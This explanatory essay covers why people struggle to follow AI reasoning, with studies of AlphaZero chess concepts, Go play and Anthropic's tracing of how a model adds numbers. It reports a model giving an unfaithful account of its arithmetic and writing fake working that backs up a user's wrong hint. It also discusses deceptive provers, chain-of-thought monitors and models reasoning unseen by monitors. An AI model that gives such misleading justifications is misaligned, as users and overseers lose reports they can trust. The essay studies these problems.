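# Legibility of machine reasoning at scale: why people may be unable to follow what AI models infer, and whether explicit justification helps

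## What it means for machine reasoning to be legible

Legibility is the degree to which a given reader can follow a piece of reasoning and spot its errors. AI researchers use the term because AI models now reach many correct conclusions, in mathematics and elsewhere, through reasoning that people struggle to follow. A reader who cannot follow the reasoning has to decide whether to trust the conclusion anyway. Researchers have tried to help in several ways, most often by getting the model to write out a justification.

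Legibility depends on who is reading and for how long. The mathematician William Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that a specialist can often explain a new proof to a colleague in the same subfield in minutes. Reading the written proof takes that colleague hours or perhaps days, and mathematicians from neighboring subfields tend to give up on understanding its basic concepts.

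### Language models and formal proofs

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It converts the text into numbers and passes them through a fixed stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds using settings learned in training. One such run, called a forward pass, yields one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the stack again for the next. The steps inside a forward pass consist only of numbers and contain no sentences that a person could read.

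Because the stack has a fixed depth, a single pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. On hard problems, models therefore write at length before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. In a model, the visible counterpart is the text written before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, or more plainly, "reasoning text". Each token goes back in as input, so the text works as scratch paper. That doesn't guarantee that it accurately records how the model reached its answer.

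Developers improve this kind of writing largely through outcome training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the text that led to right answers more likely. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that this optimises the text largely for the correctness of the final answer.

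Mathematics has a much stricter form of written reasoning, the formal proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition, from about a hundred years ago, of a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Checking such a sequence requires no knowledge of what the statements are about, so a small program can do it. People, and now models, write proofs in the programming language Lean for a program of this kind to check. Long proofs usually use lemmas, which are intermediate results that the writer proves once, names and reuses.

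### Four properties that come apart

Legibility is closely related to checkability, faithfulness and understanding, and discussions of AI often conflate these properties. Solutions are checkable if a reader or a program can reliably tell correct ones from incorrect ones, even without understanding why they are correct. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Understanding is a property of people, who understand a conclusion if they can say why it holds and reuse the idea elsewhere.

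Reasoning is legible when a person can follow each step. Suppose a car hums on the road, and a mechanic writes the customer a note blaming the right front wheel bearing. The note explains that the hum rises with road speed and not with engine speed, so it comes from the wheels. It gets louder in left-hand bends, which press on the right side, so the right bearing is at fault. The customer can follow this reasoning, but she can't test it before she pays, and following it once won't equip her to diagnose the next noise. The note is also unfaithful if he really chose the bearing because he had changed the same part on the same model last week. If he had told her "it just sounds like a bearing to me", and his ear had in fact decided the matter, the explanation would be faithful but would give her nothing to follow or test. If he had replaced the bearing without explanation and the hum had stopped,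 she could check the repair by driving home, but she would have no reasoning to follow. Her sister, an engineer, knows why worn bearings hum under load and could apply the idea to a washing machine. She understands the fault even if the mechanic left only a scrawl and the car has since been scrapped.

Researchers define legibility in different ways, and Roytburg and colleagues complain that earlier work is inconsistent. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an explanation legible if the reader can understand it well enough to spot any error. They take a court's written opinion as their model. They divide checkability into two requirements. Completeness means that a helpful writer produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a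 deceptive writer has built to look right. They also distinguish legibility from explaining how a model arrived at its solution, and note that either can exist without the other.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding standard, under which a text gets full marks for legibility if a person can read and follow it, even if the reasoning is confused or irrelevant to the answer. A second score, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. On difficult questions, five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. However, AI models did the grading, and theyRated only questions that the tested model had answered correctly. The high scores are therefore good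 evidence that the texts were in readable language, but weaker evidence that a person would have caught a mistake.

Readers may also be unable to tell which parts of a readable text led the model to its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning texts off after each step, had the model continue from that point many times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second, which uncovered a sign error in the placement of a point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. AI judges that saw only the text identified such decisive steps better than a crude baseline, but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. Extra training brought them close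 to that limit on texts that ended in a wrong answer, but much less close on texts that ended in a right one.

Understanding is what mathematicians miss most when a computer proves a theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any flat map, and their proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, an essay on the recent AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and learn from. That is a mistake on Hilbert's definition, by which a sequence of valid steps is a proof whether or not anyone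 can read it, but their complaint makes better sense as one about what proofs are for.

The philosopher Henk de Regt has proposed a criterion for understanding that an observer can apply. Krenn and Champion (2026) explain in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that, by this criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation.

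### How scale puts reasoning out of reach

Length is the most obvious obstacle. Thurston noted that mathematicians break proofs into intermediate results so that they never have to hold too much logic in their heads at once. This works for proofs of hundreds of pages, but not for the Riemann proof, which Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts at 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take about 200 days.

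A short judgement can also be impossible to follow if it combines many small considerations at once. In a model's forward pass, thousands of numbers contribute to each result, and often none of them is the main reason for it. Human intuition is somewhat similar, as when a mechanic diagnoses a fault from the sound of an engine.

Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it uses concepts that the reader lacks. Mathematicians have this problem when they read a paper from another field, but they can usually learn the missing concepts from a textbook or a colleague. A concept that a network has formed in training may have no name, and there may be nobody who can explain it.

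Finally, training may not reward a model for writing readably. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), models trained only for correctness wrote the least legible reasoning. An AI grader scored it 2.1 points below the untreated model's, while training aimed at faithfulness raised the score by 1.5 points, though both shifts are small. Kirchner and colleagues saw the same tendency in school mathematics, where training only for right answers made solutions harder for people to check. Correcting this lowered accuracy somewhat, a loss known as the legibility tax. Developers can address this obstacle directly, unlike the limits of human memory.

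### An illustration: ten thousand clues

The trouble with many small considerations is easiest to see in numbers, which here are invented. A model has to judge whether a statement is true, and starts from even odds. It has ten thousand independent clues, each of which raises the log-odds by 0.001. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the contributions of independent clues to them simply add up.) All the clues together give

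10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and e^10 ≈ 22,000,

so the odds are about 22,000 to 1 and the model is right to be nearly certain. Now someone asks for its reasons, and it cites the twenty strongest clues. In this example they are all equally strong, so any twenty will do:

20 × 0.001 = 0.02, and e^0.02 ≈ 1.02.

Based on "the reasons", the odds are about 1.02 to 1, a probability of 50.5%. The model would have to cite about 3,000 clues to raise a reader's odds to just 20 to 1.

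A short justification can thus be accurate in every line and still contain almost none of the evidence for the conclusion. A reader who rejects a true statement because the list of clues looks weak is mistaken, and one who accepts it because of the list is right only by luck, since a model could probably find twenty such clues for a false statement too.

Clues often fall into groups, so a short justification can still work. If there are ten kinds of clue and a thousand of each, ten lines are enough, each reporting that the clues of one kind together multiply the odds by about 2.7. Multiplying the ten factors gives the full 22,000. The reader can then test the summary by sampling from each group. She should also ask whether the clues are independent. If all the clues within each group merely repeated one another, the ten groups would yield odds of only 1.01 to 1, and she could not have learned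 this from a list of twenty clues. In much real evidence, a few clues carry more of the weight. If the evidence had been five clues that each doubled the odds, a list of five would have conveyed all of it.

### Carter's worry and Christiano's

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter fears that science will follow chess, where players already trust engines whose moves they cannot fully explain. He defines the legibility problem as "the risk that AI-generated scientific knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding". AI systems may express their findings in concepts that "do not map onto our own", or in forms that suit other AI systems better than human investigators. He distinguishes this problem from that of seeing inside neural networks, because he is concerned with their outputs. He stresses most the danger that discoveries could be wasted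 because no laboratory or regulator can interpret the mass of output that contains them.

Carter grants that legibility is a matter of degree. In his own example, millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some 70 years, though researchers still do not fully understand how it works. He argues that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments and trials, whereas a machine's discovery might not. But people can also run trials on a drug that a machine proposes. When an outcome is easy to test, people can still benefit from illegible reasoning, though they lose understanding and perhaps time.

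The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a harder version of this problem in 2020. He used the term "inaccessible information" for things a model may have learned that nobody can check. People can train a model to predict what Alice will say by comparing its predictions with what she does say. They can't check its account of what she is thinking this way, even if its predictions depend on a good picture of her thoughts.

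Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes a hypothetical world where people have machine learning but have not discovered Newton's laws. They train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it forecasts the planets accurately. They also want to learn the law behind the motion, but they cannot read it off the network's millions of numbers. So they train the network to add a description in words, and reward descriptions that are brief and plausible. Because they do not know the law, they cannot reward descriptions for being true, and the network learns only to sound plausible. One reader of Flint's post doubted the premise, since people had forecast the positions of the stars since antiquity without Newton's laws, and a network might do the same. This is a reasonable objection to the example, because the network may contain no law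 to extract, but people would still have no way to reward true descriptions over merely plausible ones.

### Untidiness that more work can remove

Much illegibility may be easier to reduce than either writer fears. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) draws on his doctoral work of the 1980s, in which a program looked for familiar patterns in other programs and replaced each with a call to a named routine. He suggests that an AI proof that gives no insight may have an equivalent version that people would find easier to understand. He measures comprehensibility mainly by size, relative to a library of definitions and lemmas that readers share. Writing out the same 200-line argument a thousand times takes 200,000 lines, while proving it once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time takes 1,200. Levent Alpöge, who produced the Riemann proof with Anthropic's models,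 seems to think that proof could be much shorter. He wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Physics offers some support. Krenn and Champion report that Krenn's programs have designed experiments that no human physicist could find, and that understanding one of these designs usually took weeks. Krenn's group then built an algorithm, Theseus, that represents designs as graphs and removes the parts that aren't essential. Physicists can usually understand its solutions at once. They recognised the structure of one solution well enough to extend it to a more general problem, which meets de Regt's test.

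Tidying has limits. Removing repetition doesn't help when a conclusion rests on ten thousand distinct clues. And a proof may be short only because it relies on a library its readers haven't learned, so the difficulty is now unfamiliar concepts rather than length. People therefore have to try tidying a piece of reasoning to find out how much of its illegibility is untidiness. We can judge each attempt by what they gain (perhaps a checkable answer, a true account of the model's reasons, or an idea they can reuse) and what they give up (perhaps accuracy, computing time, or months of human work).

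## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that Google DeepMind trained in chess by having it play against itself, without showing it any human games. It went on to beat both top human players and the previous generation of chess programs. Chess is convenient for testing whether people can learn from a stronger system. Players have recorded their ideas for centuries, so researchers have a fair picture of what people already know, and they can count how many good moves a player finds before and after a lesson.

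### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. In one forward pass, the network turns a position into a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The search explores a tree of moves and replies, running the network on the new positions it reaches and using the estimates to choose which moves to explore next. AlphaZero then picks the move whose continuations look best.

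If a player asks why AlphaZero made a move, the exact answer is therefore that the lines starting with that move came out with the highest value. This answer is faithful but teaches her almost nothing, because the value came from thousands of numbers inside the network. Training rewarded AlphaZero for winning, whether or not anyone could explain its moves.

In one position, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero withdrew the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the black king, but it was the only one that kept White's advantage. A more famous example comes from Go, where AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a person playing its move 37 in the second game at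 one in 10,000 (Press and Golubev, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, 2026). According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), AlphaGo may have recognised some general pattern on the board that nobody has yet identified.

### Human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess concepts inside the network. They tried to predict more than a hundred concepts, from whether a side has both its bishops to how safe its king is, from the network's internal numbers using linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the probes on positions that weren't used for fitting.

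The researchers found many of the concepts in the network, at least in part. Often a concept could be read from the network only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. They also tried to predict the network's evaluation from the difference in pieces alone, and the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

However, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. For many concepts, accuracy also stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were probably computing something else. The researchers split the activity there into recurring patterns without using human labels, and could not explain most of them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a different chess network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of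 the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn anything new from such a network.

### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took up this question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a direction in the space of a layer's internal numbers, given by a list of weights, v, much like a probe's. Schut's team had no labels, so they used AlphaZero's own choices to find the weights, whereas McGrath's team could fit them to a concept they already knew.

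For each position, the search leaves a record of the line AlphaZero chose and of lines it considered and rejected. If the chosen line served some purpose, a measure of that purpose should be higher along it. Write z⁺ for a layer's numbers at some depth in the chosen line, and z⁻ for its numbers at the same depth in a rejected one. The researchers look for weights such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth,

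where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. (There has to be some positive gap in practice, or a list of zeros would do.) Of all the lists that meet the condition, they take the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to set most of the weights to zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

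Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has only three numbers, which are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in a rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) qualify because they score the chosen line 5 and the rejected one 3. The weights (0, 0, −1) also qualify, with scores of −1 and −4. If a second rejected line gives (2, 6, 3), then (0, 1, 0) no longer qualifies, because it scores that line 6, above the chosen line's 5. But (0, 0, −1) still qualifies, because it scores the new line −3, below the chosen line's −1. The researchers narrowed down the candidates in this way, by adding rejected lines that branched off later in the search.

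The real layers are much bigger. One of the two the team searched has 16,384 numbers. The team picked these two because AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity there than grandmasters' games did, which suggested that the layers might hold ideas missing from human play. The team also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. A concept that explains such a disagreement is probably one AlphaZero learned late.

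### Filtering the candidates

Many of the resulting vectors represented well-known ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept's vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

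Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved considerably more. After 50 passes through a small set, they played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The researchers then filtered for novelty. They tried to rebuild each vector from k of the main directions in the activity that human games produce, and again from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games:

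novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions).

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of a thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The two filters do not guarantee that a concept is new to people or that people can learn it. The novelty score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a grandmaster may already know a concept that seldom comes up in play. The student network had the same design as its teacher, so people may be unable to learn a concept that it learned.

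### The grandmasters' lessons

Four grandmasters took part, all among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. The researchers thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave in the acknowledgements of their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). The published scores do not identify the players.

The players worked at home in three phases. In the first, they had two hours to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same positions with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they had two hours for new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers assigned positions to the first and third phases at random. Each player saw 36 to 48 positions, counting the repeats in the second phase.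 Each had a different set of concepts so that the researchers could try out as many as possible.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

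(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would fit 7 of 16.)

Every grandmaster improved, but the numbers are very small. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply enough variation between concepts to make it at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less decisive. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

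A bigger problem is that they describe no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without the lesson, or after studying AlphaZero's lines from random positions. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas routinely. That is plausible, though their experiment with student networks gives some reason for doubt. Networks trained on one concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was general. The players could have served as their own controls if the final test had included some concepts they had not studied.

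Luck may have played a part too. The player who started with no correct answers gained the most, and the one who started with six gained the least. We would expect this pattern if chance caused some of the differences in the first test.

### Learning from examples

The researchers never described the concepts to the players, partly because their method produces no written description and partly to avoid the risk of a bad one. Chess coaches often teach similarly, by setting puzzles on a theme.

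One player's score on one concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. The paper shows two puzzles for that concept. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5 to provoke a black pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn were not on h6. In the other puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to give up a pawn in front of White's own king.

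Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what these two plans have in common. They summarize the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, and often improving the placement of White's pieces. That could describe much good chess. The player who studied the queen move explained it much more precisely, saying that it stopped a black knight from reaching e4, protected a pawn on f4 and supported the later pawn sacrifice, which was "not natural".

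So the player could say why that move was good. The higher scores on new positions suggest that the players could also reuse some of what they had learned. If the gains are real, the players had begun to understand the concept in the sense used here, even though nobody could put it into words. The evidence is weaker that AlphaZero chose its moves because of this concept. The vector separates chosen lines from rejected ones, but AlphaZero may have chosen those lines because of something else correlated with the concept.

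AlphaZero lost no playing strength, because the researchers didn't change how it played. But they had to discard candidate concepts, and very busy grandmasters had to spend hours on a few dozen positions.

Schut and colleagues would like to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and proposes a model that gives examples of a superhuman chess concept and quizzes the learner to find gaps in her understanding. In the final test, she would predict whether the concept applies to a new position. This would separate knowledge of the concept from general chess skill better than counting good moves does.

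### What Go players picked up

Outside the laboratory, players have been studying machine play for years. Carter, though worried about illegible science, credits this practice with making today's top chess grandmasters stronger than any earlier generation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Shin and colleagues that people's Go play improved after superhuman programs appeared.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, tried to measure what had changed. They used a Go engine to estimate how strongly the groups of stones and contested areas on a board depend on one another, and called the resulting number "tension". When tension is high, a player cannot settle one area without affecting others. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019,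 just after AlphaGo's victory. It has stayed above its old level since. Professionals now play with almost as much tension as Leela Zero, a strong Go engine.

The timing of only part of the rise suggests that professionals learned from machines. Tension began to increase around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that Go programs were already improving by then, but professionals had much less reason to copy them. The later surge is easier to attribute to AI, though players also had better access to each other's games and ideas. Even if machines caused it, the data don't show whether professionals understand these more complicated positions or have just learned to play them. Professionals still make more errors as the fights build up.

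### Putting engine moves into words

Press and Golubev asked language models to explain in words why a chess engine preferred one move to another. They tested each explanation by turning it into a short program that checks whether a feature, or motif, is on the board. A good motif should be present in positions that follow the better move and absent from those that follow the worse one. It should also be absent from near misses, where play starts with the better move but a later mistake loses the advantage. The score is the lowest accuracy across these three groups, so a perfect motif gets 1.

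When asked directly, the models did badly, with Anthropic's Fable 5 averaging 0.031. Many explanations cited accidental details of the board, such as a black pawn on d6, that had little to do with who was winning. Press and Golubev then had each model propose motifs one at a time and tested them on 200,000 positions. They kept motifs that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones and did not largely repeat one already found. Their method, BinProp, explains a move by picking the motifs that best distinguish its continuations from those of the alternative. This raised Fable 5's average to 0.296, the best of eight models but still far from 1.

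The explanations are easy to read and a program can check them, but they aren't meant to report the engine's own reasoning. Many of the motifs are also familiar to players, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. Schut's team was looking for ideas outside that shared vocabulary, and had to convey them without words.

Fifteen titled chess masters compared BinProp's explanations with the models' direct answers. They preferred BinProp's in about 60% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so the preference could be due to chance. Two masters judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. None of the masters had to find a move in a new position afterwards, so it is unknown whether such explanations would have taught them more than AlphaZero's unexplained examples taught the grandmasters.

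## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Unlike a chess program, a language model can answer a user who asks for its reasons, and researchers can compare the answer with what happened inside the network. Addition suits this comparison because most people know the schoolbook method.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59 in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). But when the researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had used a different method.

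### Two routes to 95

The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One route estimates the rough size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at a total near 92. Another route uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The final layers combine the two results, and the model outputs 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that explains the method, also describes a route of intermediate precision.

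This method doesn't need a carry. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the rough estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum.

The last-digit route relies on a memorised table of digit pairs, much like the one children learn. The network has to use some such table because of how its parts work. Each part adds up a contribution from the first number, g(a), and one from the second, h(b), and becomes active if the total is above zero. (We can count any fixed threshold as part of g.) Suppose a single part were meant to detect sums of 5. Whatever the contributions are,

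[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate the part, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive. The part then also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong because neither equals 5. So the network has to recognise particular pairs first, and can then merge the pairs that have the same sum.

Lindsey's team found the part for "6 + 9" active in texts that didn't ask for a sum. In a list of scientific references, it was active when the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting volumes from 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the part for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the part handles addition and doesn't just respond to the way arithmetic questions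 look.

### Why the explanation doesn't match

The model could describe its method wrongly without any intent to mislead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that it probably learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, which usually describe carrying the 1. It learned to add because training adjusted the network's numbers until right answers became more likely. The training text didn't describe the resulting method, because nobody knew it, and neither kind of learning required the model's explanation to match how it adds.

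The explanation is still useful because each step is correct and a reader can use it to check that the answer is 95. It also partly matches what the network did, which included looking up 6 + 9. But someone who took it as a report of the model's method would expect errors mainly in sums that need a carry, whereas a bad rough estimate could put the answer out by 10 in any sum.

A mismatch does more harm when the model can't do the calculation at all. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. They looked inside the network and saw that it had worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5. A reader would think the model had confirmed the hand calculation, but it had only copied the result. When they changed the hint, the written working changed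 to reach the new answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the hint was.

### How the researchers traced the sum

A network's basic units, its neurons, are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute for the parts of the network that contain neurons. They kept the original attention layers, which move information from one token to another. The substitute has 30 million units, called features, and was trained to reproduce the outputs of the layers it replaces while using few features at once. On average, about 235 features are active per token.

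Ameisen and colleagues usually name a feature by looking at texts that activate it. For addition, they also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A diagonal stripe on such a plot means that the feature depends on the sum, while a regular grid means that it depends on the last digits. The plots showed that the names they had given from ordinary text alone were often wrong. For example, they had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that marks any sum ending in 5. Researchers can't test most subjects this completely, so similar mistakes probably go unnoticed.

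The substitute reproduces the original layers' outputs with an average error of about 22%. For each prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the two disagree, so that the final output matches exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size gives some idea of how much the explanation leaves out.

They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the output. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

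(activity of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t).

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so they show exactly what activated it in the substitute. The researchers remove the less important features and arrows, and manually group features with similar roles.

Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, the researchers reverse the sign of a group of features in the original and see what changes. When they did this to the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit route broke down, but the rough estimate mostly survived. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The tests support separate routes for size and last digit, but the researchers do not fully understand how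 the last-digit route responds to these changes. They also tried each change over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes the graph look somewhat more accurate than it is.

### Why most graphs stay hard to read

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

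Longer prompts make this much worse, because the number of feature pairs that could be connected grows with the square of the length. With 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 features and up to about 2.8 million pairs, while a reasoning text of 1,000 tokens could have about 28 billion pairs. Each graph also explains only one output token, so a full account of the text would need about a thousand graphs.

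Removing minor features makes a graph easier to follow but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important features it accounts for. One graph scored 0.87 with 236 features and other nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. A person can take in 27 nodes, but that version leaves out more than 40% of the input to the important features. The ten thousand clues presented the same difficulty. Grouping similar features helps here too, but the researchers had to do it by hand because no automatic method worked well enough.

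Some short graphs leave out the important step. When the researchers asked what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because that letter belonged to the correct option. It did not show how the model identified that option, because that step depended on which earlier tokens the attention layers drew on, and the method takes this as given.

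Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a faithful description apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in fairly simple cases. Cammarata is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In an old image-recognition network, he found almost none of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. In a network with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, he could interpret 99% to 100% of them. If language models are similar, researchers could study the neurons directly and avoid the substitute's errors, but they would still have to explain how thousands of interpretable neurons act together.

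### Turning internal activity into text

By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had largely stopped trying to explain whole mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is tractable so far. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its working models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

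Lindsey also says this is urgent because models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down, even when nobody has built them to reason internally over many steps. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. People who monitor only the written text may therefore see less and less of the reasoning that matters.

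Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one translation tool. They start with three copies of the same language model. The first copy stays as it is and reads ordinary text. At some point in its layers, they record its activation, the list of numbers that represents its internal state there. They train the second copy, the verbalizer, to turn this list into a written description. They train the third, the reconstructor, to turn the description back into a list of numbers:

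original numbers → description → reconstructed numbers.

The score is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original, and reinforcement learning adjusts both copies to raise the score. At first the descriptions are poor and the reconstructions inaccurate, but both improve with training.

This partly solves the problem in Alex Flint's story about planetary motion, where people could reward a network's descriptions only for being brief and plausible. With a reconstruction score, people can reward a description for carrying information about the network's state, even if they don't know in advance what that state means.

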